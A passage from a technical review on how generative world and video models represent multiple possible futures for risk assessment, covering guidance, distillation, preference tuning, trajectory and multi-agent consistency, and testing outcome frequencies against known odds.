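These results provide little evidence about how well the models represent separate futures. The simulations are deterministic, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the models' limited knowledge, and the ideal forecast is a single trajectory. Checking coverage one variable at a time also cannot detect errors in the joint distribution. The study is good evidence about latent compression and interval width, but it does not show whether a CRPS-trained ensemble would give a pedestrian's two options the right probabilities. Such an ensemble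 generates each sample in one pass, so it is also subject to Salmona's limit.

### Guidance

A diffusion or flow model can leave training with the right distribution and lose it afterwards, because developers adjust samplers to make individual outputs look better. *Classifier-free guidance* is the most widespread adjustment. The network estimates the noise in a sample twice, once with the condition $c$, such as a text prompt or an action, and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, write it as

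$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{cfg}}=\epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty condition and $w$ is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 gives the model's own conditional distribution. At higher scales, the sampler aims roughly at a density proportional to $p(x\mid c)^{w}\,p(x)^{1-w}$, which favours outcomes that are more common under the condition than in general.

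Suppose pedestrians step out with probability 2% in the current scene and 20% across all recordings. With a guidance scale of 3, the odds of stepping out become $(0.02/0.98)^3\times(0.8/0.2)^2$, a probability of 0.014%. If pedestrians step out in only 0.5% of the recordings, the same scale raises the probability in this scene to 25%. Guidance can therefore understate or overstate a danger, depending on how its probability in the scene compares with its probability across the training data.

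Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the effect in image models by drawing up to 256 images per prompt and scoring the best of the first $k$. With one image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did best at a guidance scale of 7. With a few more images, a scale of 3.5 did better than 7, and with enough images so did a scale of 1. Under strong guidance, some prompts succeeded nearly every time and others never did, as expected of a sampler that keeps returning to the same outcomes. Moderate guidance did not cause this problem in another model, FLUX.1-dev, on one of the benchmarks.

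For a risk estimate, the guidance scale should be 1 unless a test against recorded frequencies supports another value. Users often can't change the scale, however. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models against events with known odds, and only one had an adjustable guidance scale.

### Distillation into fewer steps

*Distillation* trains a fast student model to imitate a slow teacher. A student may need four steps where its teacher needs 50, which makes it attractive for generating thousands of rollouts. A popular method, *distribution matching distillation* (DMD), minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the direction

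$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{student}}}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}\right]$$

This loss is an average over the student's own samples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Forcing Distillation* that a student that has dropped a mode generates no samples there, so the loss provides no gradient to bring the mode back. A student that always leaves the pedestrian at the kerb has a loss of only $\ln(1/0.98)=0.02$ nats. Samples in the gap between the modes, where the teacher's density is close to zero, would raise the loss far more. A student with few steps and a limited slope therefore has a lower loss if it drops the rare mode than if it reaches that mode but also generates samples in the gap.

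In 2026, several groups measured the resulting loss of variety in video models. Chen, Liu and colleagues distilled Wan2.1, an open video model, into a four-step student and generated eight videos for each of 140 prompts. A standard measure of visual difference across these videos fell from 0.301 for the teacher to 0.190 for the student, and the differences between camera paths fell by 84%. Checking only quality would have missed this loss, because the average quality score barely changed, from 0.899 for the teacher to 0.901 for the student.

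Duan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty DMD*, traced the loss of variety through models that generate video one chunk at a time, as a world model does. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of distinct videos in a set. The score fell from 4.9 for a multi-step teacher to 3.6 for its student. It recovered to 4.6 when the teacher generated only the first chunk and the student generated the rest, but stayed at 3.6 when the roles were swapped. Between 94% and 97% of the variation in later chunks came from differences in the chunks before them, so later chunks restore little of the variety the student loses at the start.

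That result is a concern for long rollouts, but it comes from videos generated from text, where the first chunk fixes the whole scene. A world model starts from real observations that already fix the scene, and the uncertain part may be a pedestrian's decision several seconds in. These experiments don't measure whether students lose that kind of branch at the same rate.

Not all distillation reduces variety. In a controlled comparison on images, Wang, Wu and colleagues distilled the same teacher with different losses. DMD2, a later version of DMD, lost variety as training went on, while MeanFlow, which learns to cover long stretches of the teacher's sampling path in one step, kept it. They found a similar pattern in video. Two students trained by distribution matching beat their teacher when the comparison allowed only a few samples, but fell behind as the number of samples grew. A student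 trained to follow the teacher's path retained more variety of content but had lower visual quality.

Methods for restoring lost variety need the same scrutiny. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the loss to the first denoising step and adds a small correction there, without repeating the distillation. One corrected image model showed more variety than its 28-step teacher. In a risk estimate, too much variety is an error, as is too little. Duan and colleagues restore variety by adding randomness to the first chunk and to the stored history, but their procedure does not calibrate this randomness to how often each outcome happens.

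An engineer with access to the teacher can check a student by comparing their rollouts. If 1,000 rollouts of each from the same starting point contain 20 accidents for the teacher and 5 for the student, the student misses most of the accident risk that the teacher predicts. If the teacher is too slow for the full assessment, it can still generate the first chunk of each rollout or be run on a sample of the situations.

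### Preference tuning

Developers also tune generators to produce outputs that people like, using a reward model trained on human ratings. If the tuning penalizes departures from the original distribution $p(x)$ with strength $\beta$, the optimal distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If raters dislike videos of accidents and the reward for them is lower by $2\beta$, the probability of the pedestrian stepping out falls from 2% to 0.28%. This can happen unintentionally if raters score videos for attractiveness.

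So far, the loss of diversity from preference tuning has been measured in image models. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a severe loss from existing tuning methods and suggests that biases in the reward models may be the cause. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) describes the loss as a common result of optimising a reward too hard, and checks for it by measuring the average difference between pairs of generated images. That check would miss the loss of the pedestrian, because removing 2% of outcomes hardly changes the average. It is safer to assess risk with the model as it was before preference tuning.

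### Matching the family to the need

If the assessment requires the probability of one specified outcome and the state is a short list of numbers, a mixture density network is the simplest model that can represent separate futures. For images and video, the realistic options are token models and diffusion or flow models, and the choice between them depends partly on whether the engineer can control the sampling settings. A CRPS-trained ensemble suits systems with smooth dynamics when the engineer needs very many samples with little compute per sample. The table compares the model families after ordinary training.

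| Family | Separate futures | Dependence between variables in a step | Probability of a given outcome | Network passes per step | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ensemble | Only where networks disagree | Covariances, often left out | Formula | One | Shape of the residuals |
| Mixture density network | Yes, up to the number of components | Yes, but limited if covariances are diagonal | Formula | One | Weight of the dangerous component across training runs |
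| Categorical latent states | Yes | Only through the memory | Exact for latent states | One | Whether decoded states still contain the hazard |
| Tokens predicted in sequence | Yes | Yes | Exact for tokens | One per token | Temperature and truncation |
| Normalizing flow | With a trail between them | Yes | Exact density | One or more, by design | Samples in the gaps |
| Diffusion or flow matching | Yes, but proportions can be wrong | Yes | Costly to calculate | Three to 50 or more | Event frequency as steps increase; guidance scale |
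| VAE or GAN | With a trail, or with modes missing | Yes | Not readily available | One | Missing outcomes |
| CRPS-trained ensemble | With a trail between them | Possible, but the averaged loss does not reward it | Not readily available | One | Whether whole futures are consistent |
| Distilled diffusion model | Often fewer than the teacher's | Yes | Not readily available | One to four | Event frequency against the teacher's |

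## Keeping predicted futures consistent over time and between agents

As the earlier ten-step example showed, a world model can give the right probability at every moment and still give the wrong overall risk, and the error can be larger over a longer horizon. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of being in danger at each of 100 time steps. If the only source of danger is a worn brake that 1% of robots have, and it endangers them for the whole trip, then 1% of trips are dangerous. If danger instead arises independently at each step, the probability of at least one dangerous step is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The table adds intermediate cases, where danger comes in spells that start and end at random.

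| How the danger behaves | Chance at any one step | Chance of danger within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One persistent condition | 1% | 1% |
| Spells of 100 steps on average | 1% | 2% |
| Spells of 10 steps on average | 1% | 10% |
| Independent at each step | 1% | 63% |
| Never twice on the same trip | 1% | 100% |

A model that predicts one step at a time gets this right only if its state carries the persistent condition from step to step. If the state includes brake wear, a rollout that starts with a worn brake keeps it, and the rollouts give a 1% overall chance of danger. If the state omits brake wear, the model can do no better than predict a 1% chance of danger at every step, and the rollouts give an overall chance of 63%.

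Dependence between agents matters in the same way. Two cars approach a junction on different roads, and each has a 50% chance of entering it in the next few seconds. If they yield to each other, so that exactly one goes, the chance that both enter is 0%. If a fault turns both their signals green at the same time, so that either both go or neither does, the chance is 50%. A model that predicts each car independently gives 25% in both cases. The marginal probabilities are consistent with any figure from 0% to 50%, so assuming independence can understate the risk.

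### One sampled model for each rollout

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. One believes each toss gives heads with probability 2/3, independently of the others. The other believes the coin gives only heads, with probability 2/3, or only tails, with probability 1/3. Both put the chance of tails on any single toss at 1/3, so scoring these predictions one toss at a time cannot distinguish the forecasters. However, the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it a probability of 1 in 3.

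The second forecaster's uncertainty is epistemic, since a single toss would remove it. A program that simulates this forecaster has to sample the coin once and keep it for the whole sequence. If it resampled the coin before every toss, it would produce the first forecaster's predictions. The same applies to a world model that has epistemic uncertainty about its environment's rules. The environment follows one set of rules throughout, so each rollout should use one sampled version of them.

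Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, turn this into a general design. The network receives an extra input $z$, the *epistemic index*, and the joint prediction for inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ averages over it:

$$\hat P(y_{1:\tau})=\int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat P_\theta(y_t\mid x_t,z)$$

All the predictions inside the product share one $z$. In an ensemble, $z$ is the number of the network, so sharing one $z$ means using the same network for a whole rollout, which was one of Chua and colleagues' two options. Large ensembles need a lot of computation, so the paper adds a small network, the *epinet*, that takes $z$ and the main network's internal features and adjusts the output. On a standard image-classification benchmark, this gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

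Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, use a simple system to show what redrawing does to the spread of futures:

$$x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+\theta+w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is noise drawn independently at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\theta$ is an unknown constant offset. Suppose the uncertainty about $\theta$ also has a standard deviation of 1. A program can draw $\theta$ once per rollout or redraw it at every step. Both methods give the same distribution for any single step taken on its own, but after 20 steps from zero, the position has a standard deviation of 13.2 with the first method and 4.2 with the second. If positions above 12 are dangerous, the probability of danger at step 20 is 18% and 0.2% respectively.

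Gaussian processes are probability distributions over whole functions, fitted to data. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) found that earlier methods for predicting with these models wrongly treated successive states as independent. Hewing and colleagues describe two ways to sample correctly. The first treats each sampled transition as if it were new data and updates the model before drawing the next, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the horizon. The second draws an approximate function at the start and follows it to the end, which takes computation that grows in proportion to the horizon.

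Keeping one network per rollout helps only if the networks' predictions differ enough. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of model on small artificial classification problems and measured their error on single predictions and on ten predictions jointly.

| Model | Error on one prediction | Error on ten jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
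| Ordinary ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling of network weights by Langevin dynamics | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network, even on joint predictions. A *prior function* is a fixed random network added to each member to keep the members different where data are scarce. The test problems were two-dimensional and had no dynamics, so the size of the gain may not carry over to world models. But the result is a good reason not to assume that five networks trained on nearly the same data capture the model's epistemic uncertainty.

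Wen and colleagues also show that joint predictions affect which action is best. In their example, a service recommends two of four films to a viewer who has one of two tastes, each equally likely. Two of the films appeal moderately to both types of viewer, and each has an average 62% chance of being liked. The other two each appeal strongly to one type and bore the other, for an average of 50%. Recommending the two films with the highest marginal probabilities leaves a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither, while recommending one film for each taste leaves almost no chance of this. Similarly, two backup sensors that fail in different weather can be safer together than two that are individually more reliable but both fail in fog.

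Wen and colleagues prove a bound on how much expected reward an agent can lose by acting on an imperfect joint forecast. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the forecast has an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of $d$ from the ideal one, the loss is at most $\sqrt{2d}$. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.001 would require $d$ to be under 0.0000005 nats, which is so demanding that the bound is of little use for rare accidents.

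A simulation should redraw each uncertain quantity as often as that quantity changes in the world. It can redraw wind gusts at every step, but it should keep the friction of an icy road fixed while the car is on it, and use the same sampled version of the model for the whole rollout.

### One mode for the whole trajectory

A driver's intention also persists, so someone who has decided to turn left will still be turning left a second later. A model that samples the decision again at every step produces drivers who constantly change their minds. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang adapts the mixture density network to prevent this. The model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts a learned representation of the future instead of its pixels. Huang builds it in three levels.

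The first level gives each future step its own mixture of Gaussians. If $z_{t+h}$ is the representation $h$ steps ahead, the probability of a whole future is

$$p_{\mathrm{I}}(z_{t+1:t+H})=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{k,h}\,\mathcal N(z_{t+h};\mu_{k,h},\Sigma_{k,h})\right]$$

A program that samples from this draws a new component at every step, which is how the robot in Huang's earlier example came to switch sides and pass through the obstacle. The second level draws one component, $k$, for the whole trajectory:

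$$p_{\mathrm{II}}(z_{t+1:t+H})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\left[\prod_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal N(z_{t+h};\mu_{k,h},\Sigma_{k,h})\right]$$

Only the order of the sum and the product has changed. With the same weights, means and covariances, both formulas give the same marginal at each step. In training, however, a single component now has to account for the entire recorded trajectory.

The third level compares two routes to the same forecast. The model can predict several steps ahead directly, or it can apply a one-step transition repeatedly. The *Chapman–Kolmogorov condition* says that for a process whose state contains everything relevant, the routes must agree:

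$$p(z_{t+2}\mid z_t)=\int p(z_{t+2}\mid z_{t+1})\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t)\,dz_{t+1}$$

Suppose the one-step model gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 1% probability of stepping into the road each second, and no chance of stepping back. The probability that the pedestrian is in the road after two seconds must then be $0.01+0.99\times0.01=1.99\%$. If the direct two-second forecast gives 5%, at least one of the two is wrong.

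Huang penalises such disagreement with the *energy distance*, $2\,\mathbb E\|X-Y\|-\mathbb E\|X-X'\|-\mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are samples from one route and $Y$ and $Y'$ are samples from the other. This distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalty adjusts only the one-step model, moving it towards the direct forecast, so an error in the direct forecast can spread to the one-step model.

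### What the MDN-VJEPA experiments found

In four experiments, Huang compared forecasts with the known true distributions of simulated systems. In the branching experiment, a point moved to one of two well-separated places. The mixture's energy distance from the true distribution was 0.0022, compared with 0.191 for a single Gaussian with almost the same number of parameters. When the two places were so close that their distributions overlapped heavily, the Gaussian did just as well. The mixture's branch probabilities were off by 1.2 percentage points on average. Even in the most lopsided setting, the less likely branch occurred about one time in six, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts of dangers with a probability of 2% or less.

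The navigation experiment tested what happens when a planner uses only the average future. A robot had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.18. Whichever direction it chose, its path then shifted at random by 0.24 to one side or the other, plus a little noise. Heading straight for the obstacle was safe because both possible paths cleared it, although their average ran through the middle. Aiming 0.25 to one side sent one of the two paths almost straight through the obstacle, with a probability of 59%, although the mean path looked safe because it passed 0.21 from the centre.

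| What the planner used | Collisions | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Full mixture, lowest expected cost | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| Full mixture, lowest CVaR | 0.16% | 1.17 |
| Single Gaussian, full distribution | 0.00% | 1.45 |
| Weighted branches with no spread | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| True simulator, lowest expected cost | 0.18% | 1.16 |

The first two rows use the same trained model, so their results differ only because of how the planner used it. The Gaussian planner avoided every collision but took a 25% longer route, because its single broad distribution assigned probability to the empty space between the paths.

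The mixture used for planning gave failure probabilities that were off by 5.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for samples from the true simulator. The planner still did well because it was choosing between actions that almost never failed and actions that failed about half the time. Its success is therefore not evidence that the risk figures were accurate, and an error of several points would be too large in an estimate of a 1% risk.

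The simulated-video experiment isolated the effect of keeping one mode throughout a trajectory. An object could turn down, go straight or turn up, and both versions of the model represented all three options at every step. When the model sampled a new component at each step, 99.6% of trajectories switched between options at least once. When it kept one component per trajectory, none did, and the energy distance from the true trajectories fell from 0.625 to 0.015. A single Gaussian scored 0.670, so representing the correct modes at each step helped very little unless each trajectory kept to one of them. The errors in the branch probabilities were about the same in both versions, 1.2 and 1.4 points, and would not have revealed the problem.

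The last experiment tested the Chapman–Kolmogorov penalty on forecasts up to 16 steps ahead. The penalty reduced the disagreement between the two routes by 16% overall, though not at 16 steps. At that horizon, the repeated one-step forecast became slightly less accurate, with its energy distance from the truth rising from 0.0041 to 0.0064. The trade-off was sharper in the navigation task, where disagreement fell by 22% but the average error in the branch probabilities rose from 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points. For risk assessment, comparing the two routes is therefore more useful as a test than as a training target. Anyone who trains on it should check afterwards that the event probabilities have not shifted.

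Huang acknowledges other limits. None of the experiments trained an encoder on natural video or used a real robot. The number of components is fixed in advance, and nothing guarantees that one of them will represent a rare future. Given the mode, the model treats deviations at different steps as independent, so a car that is slightly too fast at one moment is no more likely to be too fast at the next. Only the direct forecast shares a mode across steps. When the one-step model runs repeatedly, it draws a new component each time, so a decision persists only if the state records it.

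### A fixed set of futures

Song, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-JEPA*, get whole-trajectory consistency in a simpler way. Their model outputs a fixed number of complete futures, each with a probability but no Gaussian spread around it, and decodes each one separately. They tried two ways of training it. *Specialisation* updates only the future closest to what happened, as WIMLE does. *Full-set training* uses the energy score, which applies the CRPS formula to distances between whole trajectories and so accounts for all the futures and their probabilities.

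On Argoverse 2, a large public collection of recorded traffic, the model predicted six possible paths for one road user over six seconds. Full-set training improved the energy score by 6.5% over specialisation and by 12.8% over a mixture density network. It also kept an effective 5.4 distinct futures in use, compared with the mixture network's 3.8. A version with the same number of parameters that predicted one latent future and split it into six paths only at the output had a slightly worse score and fewer effective futures.

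When Song and colleagues gave all six futures equal probability, the energy score got only 1.3% worse. The score depended mostly on whether the paths were in the right places. For risk assessment, a good score is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are right. Specialised training can also help find possible outcomes. In a maze with teleporters, the specialised version's predictions contained a verified route in 19.2% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the mixture network.

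Each paper finds its own kind of model better, but neither comparison is quite fair to the other model. Song and colleagues scored the mixture network only on its six means and weights, leaving out its main advantage, the spread. Huang compared against a small stand-in for Branch-JEPA, not the full system. Still, the navigation results suggest that leaving out the spread makes a planner less safe. The planner that used branches without spread collided in 6.0% of runs, probably because it ignored the noise and accepted paths that only just cleared the obstacle. A set of six futures also can't represent a seventh, or anything beyond its most extreme member. It suits a planner that needs a short list of possibilities to prepare for, but it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of a rare accident.

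### Errors that build up over a rollout

A model can keep its modes consistent and still drift from reality. During training, it usually predicts from recorded frames, but in a rollout it predicts from its own output, which contains small errors absent from the training frames. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes how this mismatch, called *exposure bias*, lets those errors compound.

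How fast prediction errors grow depends on the system. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 cm. If the dynamics leave existing errors unchanged, the total after 50 steps is 50 cm. If the dynamics shrink them by 10% per step, as when a driver steers back to the middle of the lane, the total never exceeds 10 cm. If the dynamics enlarge them by 10% per step, as in a skid, the total reaches 11.6 m after 50 steps. A model tested only on ordinary driving can therefore look stable but fail in the situations that matter most.

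The obvious remedy is to train the model on its own output, but *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains a problem with this. The usual loss for a diffusion model compares a prediction with the true next frame, and no recording shows what would have happened after a history that the model generated itself.

Developers have found several training methods that address this problem. *Diffusion forcing* keeps the recorded history but adds a different amount of noise to each frame, so that the model learns to work from imperfect input. *LIVE* (2026) argues that noisy real frames still differ from the errors a model makes itself. *Self-forcing* trains on generated histories and replaces the usual loss with one that compares whole distributions of video, often distribution matching distillation. That loss hardly penalises a model for dropping a rare mode, so a model trained this way can drift less but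 also stop generating rare events such as accidents. According to *Rolling Forcing*, severe errors also return once a video runs past the length used in training.

Another approach keeps the recorded frames as the target. *iMaC* (2026), a world model for robots, splits each recording into chunks and starts every chunk after the first from the model's own previous output. *Sword* (2026) stores the model's earlier predictions and mixes them in gradually, because a sudden change can make training unstable. Both methods are reasonable when the actions almost determine the outcome, as they often do for a robot arm.

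When a scene can unfold in more than one way, training against recorded targets can teach a model false dynamics. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in 2% of generated chunks. In 98% of those cases, the matching recording shows the pedestrian staying at the kerb, so the model learns that people in the road reappear on the kerb a moment later. The generated video stays close to the recordings, but a danger that should last several seconds becomes brief. Developers can check for this by measuring how long sampled pedestrians who step out stay in the road.

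Two other methods train the model to recover from its mistakes or avoid them. *BAgger* (2025) starts from real video, lets the model's rollout deteriorate, and plays the result backwards to give an example of bad frames turning into good ones. It reports better quality over long videos than with training on recorded or noisy histories. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) generates several continuations, scores each with a reward, and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Rewarding continuations for looking right does not ensure that each outcome occurs at the right rate, so the warnings about preference tuning also apply here.

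An engineer can check for drift in event probabilities by applying the Chapman–Kolmogorov idea to ordinary recordings. One set of rollouts starts at the beginning of each recording and runs for ten seconds. A second set starts from the real frame at nine seconds and runs for one second. If the controlled vehicle behaves as it did in the recordings, the average probability of a pedestrian being in the road at ten seconds should be the same in both sets. If the long rollouts give 0.5% and the short ones 2%, the long ones have probably drifted towards futures with too few pedestrians in the road. Agreement between the two sets doesn't prove that either figure is right.

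### Predicting several road users together

Most of the methods so far keep one agent's future consistent with itself. At the junction, the two cars' futures also have to be consistent with each other. Many forecasting systems predict each road user separately, which amounts to multiplying their distributions, as *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes it:

$$p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)\quad\text{instead of}\quad p(s_1,s_2,\dots,s_n)$$

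Each factor can depend on where the other cars have been, but not on what they are about to do. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes such a forecast as an average over everything the other cars might do.

*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get a joint forecast. The one that takes the least computation keeps the separate predictions and ranks their combinations by multiplying the probabilities. This needs no retraining, but eight road users with six possible paths each have about 1.7 million combinations, so the program has to search for the best ones. A more serious problem is that multiplying the probabilities again assumes that the road users move independently. If two cars each have a 60% chance of entering the junction, the top-ranked combination, at 36%, is the one where both enter and crash.

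The second way trains the model to output whole scenes. Scene $k$ contains the $k$-th path of every road user, and the loss picks the scene that best matches what all of them did:

$$\mathcal L=\min_k\frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\hat y^{\,k}_{n,t},\,y_{n,t}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of road users, $T$ the number of time steps and $\ell$ the error in one position. One car entering while the other waits can now be a single scene with its own probability. But training updates only the scene that best matches each recording, so the others can become implausible. A fixed number of scenes also quickly becomes too few as cars are added. Three cars with two options each have eight combinations, more than six scenes can cover.

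*Scene Transformer* (2021) found that predicting vehicles jointly produced fewer overlaps between the predicted vehicles than predicting each one separately. However, the joint version was less accurate when each vehicle was scored on its own, and the gap widened as the number of vehicles grew. A buyer who compares models only on single-vehicle accuracy would therefore tend to choose the one that predicts more overlaps.

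The third way is to generate scenes by sampling. Konstantinidis and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder, which draws a hidden code for every road user and decodes all the codes together into one scene. Other systems remove noise from all the paths at once, or predict short movements as tokens. Because the number of samples is not fixed, these models can represent an outcome that happens once in 1,000 scenes, if training has given it the right probability.

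A model that predicts fewer overlaps between vehicles does not necessarily estimate risk better. Suppose that at one junction a driver fails to yield once in 1,000 times, and both cars enter. Predicting each car separately puts the chance of this at 25%, which is obviously too high. A joint model that produces six scenes without overlaps puts it at zero, which is also wrong but looks plausible and would pass a check for overlapping vehicles.

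## Testing outcome frequencies with repeated rollouts

Detecting an omission, such as the driver who fails to yield, requires comparing how often the outcome occurs in the rollouts with how often it occurs in reality. This comparison is simplest when the odds follow from the situation itself, as with a fair die, or when people can repeat the real situation, for example by having a robot attempt the same grasp 50 times.

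### The procedure

1. Fix the starting observation and the action, or the policy that will choose the actions. Only the random seed may change between rollouts.
2. List the possible outcomes, the rule for recognising each one and the reference probabilities before generating anything.
3. Draw the rollouts with the same sampler settings that the risk assessment will use.
4. Assign each rollout to one outcome, or mark it unreadable if the video breaks down or ends too early.
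5. Report the unreadable share separately.
6. Compare the outcome shares among the readable rollouts with the reference.
7. Work out how large a difference a perfect model would show with the same number of readable rollouts, and subtract it.

The usual measure in step 6 is total variation distance. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of readable rollouts with outcome $i$ and $q_i$ is its reference probability, the distance is

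$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat p_i-q_i|$$

It can be stated in percentage points, from 0 to 100, as the share of probability that the model has assigned to the wrong outcomes.

Step 1 can fail without anyone noticing. *Motion Without State* (2026) reports that one closed video model, Seedance, ignored the seed, and that another, Wan 3.0, did not reproduce its video when given the same seed again. Frequencies are still valid if every request draws fresh noise, but an engineer can't regenerate a particular accident to examine it. A service that returned a stored video for a repeated request would be worse, because 50 rollouts might then be one rollout counted 50 times. An engineer can check for this in a minute by looking for identical files.

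### One result worked by hand

Sadeghi and colleagues applied this procedure to games of chance in their benchmark, CaliBench. In one scene a ball rolls into a symmetric Y-shaped fork, so each channel should get half of the balls. The video model WAN-2.7 generated 32 readable videos with a total variation distance of 25 points, which means that 24 balls took one channel and 8 took the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\left(|0.75-0.5|+|0.25-0.5|\right)=0.25$$

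A perfect model would rarely produce exactly 16 of each. With 32 fair draws, the count differs from 16 by 2.24 on average, or 7.0 points. This is the *sampling floor*, the distance expected from chance alone. Sadeghi and colleagues subtract it and rescale so that a perfect model averages zero. A distance of 25 points then becomes $(25-7)/(100-7)=19\%$.

Whether chance could explain the whole gap is a separate question. They answer it with the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between observed counts $O_i$ and expected counts $E_i$, each divided by the expected count:

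$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}=\frac{8^2}{16}+\frac{8^2}{16}=8$$

A fair fork would give a split at least this uneven only 0.7% of the time, so WAN-2.7 almost certainly favours one channel. The strength of that bias is much less certain, since the data are consistent with any probability for that channel between about 58% and 87%.

For any set of reference probabilities and $n$ readable rollouts, the floor is

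$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{TV}]=\frac1n\sum_i(m_i+1)\binom{n}{m_i+1}q_i^{\,m_i+1}(1-q_i)^{\,n-m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is $nq_i$ rounded down. It rises quickly with the number of outcomes.

| Equally likely outcomes | Floor, 32 rollouts | Floor, 100 rollouts | Floor, 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 points | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 15.9 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 17.1 | 5.5 |

For planning, *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) gives ½√(k/n) as a quick upper limit on the floor, where k is the number of outcomes and n is the number of rollouts. For a six-sided die and 32 rollouts, the limit is 22 percentage points.

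### What a passed test is worth

The chi-squared test assumes that the model is calibrated, so it can produce evidence against calibration but never for it. With 32 rollouts, it also misses many calibration errors. Sadeghi and colleagues calculated how large an error would have to be for the test to detect it at least 80% of the time. The threshold is 24 percentage points for two equally likely outcomes (a split of 74 to 26), 26 points for a die, and 49 points for a board with 11 bins.

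Showing that a model is close enough takes a different calculation. A bound from Berend and Kontorovich's *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012), as *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) restates it, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the observed shares of $k$ outcomes lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{4n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

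of the model's true probabilities. For a die at 95% confidence, this margin is 43 points with 32 rollouts and 7.7 points with 1,000. Adding it to the observed distance gives an upper limit on the model's real error. So 32 rollouts are enough to expose a badly wrong model and far too few to clear a good one. The gap between the two tasks widens as outcomes multiply. According to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021), testing for exact equality takes a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, while showing closeness can take a number that grows almost in proportion to it.

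### Nine scenes with known odds

CaliBench has nine scenes. Two are Galton boards, in which a ball drops through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins. The other seven are the fork, a double pendulum, a die, a playing card, a person choosing a direction at a T-junction, a lottery machine with 20 balls, and a roulette wheel scored by colour. Six video models generated 32 videos of each scene from the same opening frame and text. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each video's outcome three times, and the majority reading was recorded.

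For each combination of model and scene, Sadeghi and colleagues report scorability, the share of videos with a readable outcome, and calibration, the distance computed from the readable videos alone. The double pendulum shows why both are necessary. No model produced more than three readable videos of it, usually because the rods bent or broke, so calibration could not be measured.

Of the 54 combinations, 44 had enough readable videos to test. After correction for multiple testing, 28 were significantly miscalibrated, usually because the outcomes were too concentrated. In Veo 3.1's videos, the die landed on the same face 32 times out of 32, which is 83 points from a fair die's distribution, against a floor of 16. On the Galton boards, most models' videos showed far more balls landing near the middle bin than the 24.6% that belong in it, though each of these videos could pass for a real one.

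Success in one scene predicted little about success in another. HappyHorse's readable fork videos split evenly, 15 to 15, but its die results were off by 80 points.

Roulette is the scene closest to a risk question, because green should come up only once in 37 spins on average. SeeDance-2.0 produced green in 4 of 27 readable videos, more than five times too often. Its total variation distance was only 12 points, barely above a floor of 9, but the chi-squared test clearly rejected its distribution because that test divides each error by the expected count. As in the kerb example, a small distance can hide a large relative error in a rare outcome. HappyHorse produced no green in 31 videos, but this is inconclusive because a fair wheel would produce no green in 31 spins 43% of the time.

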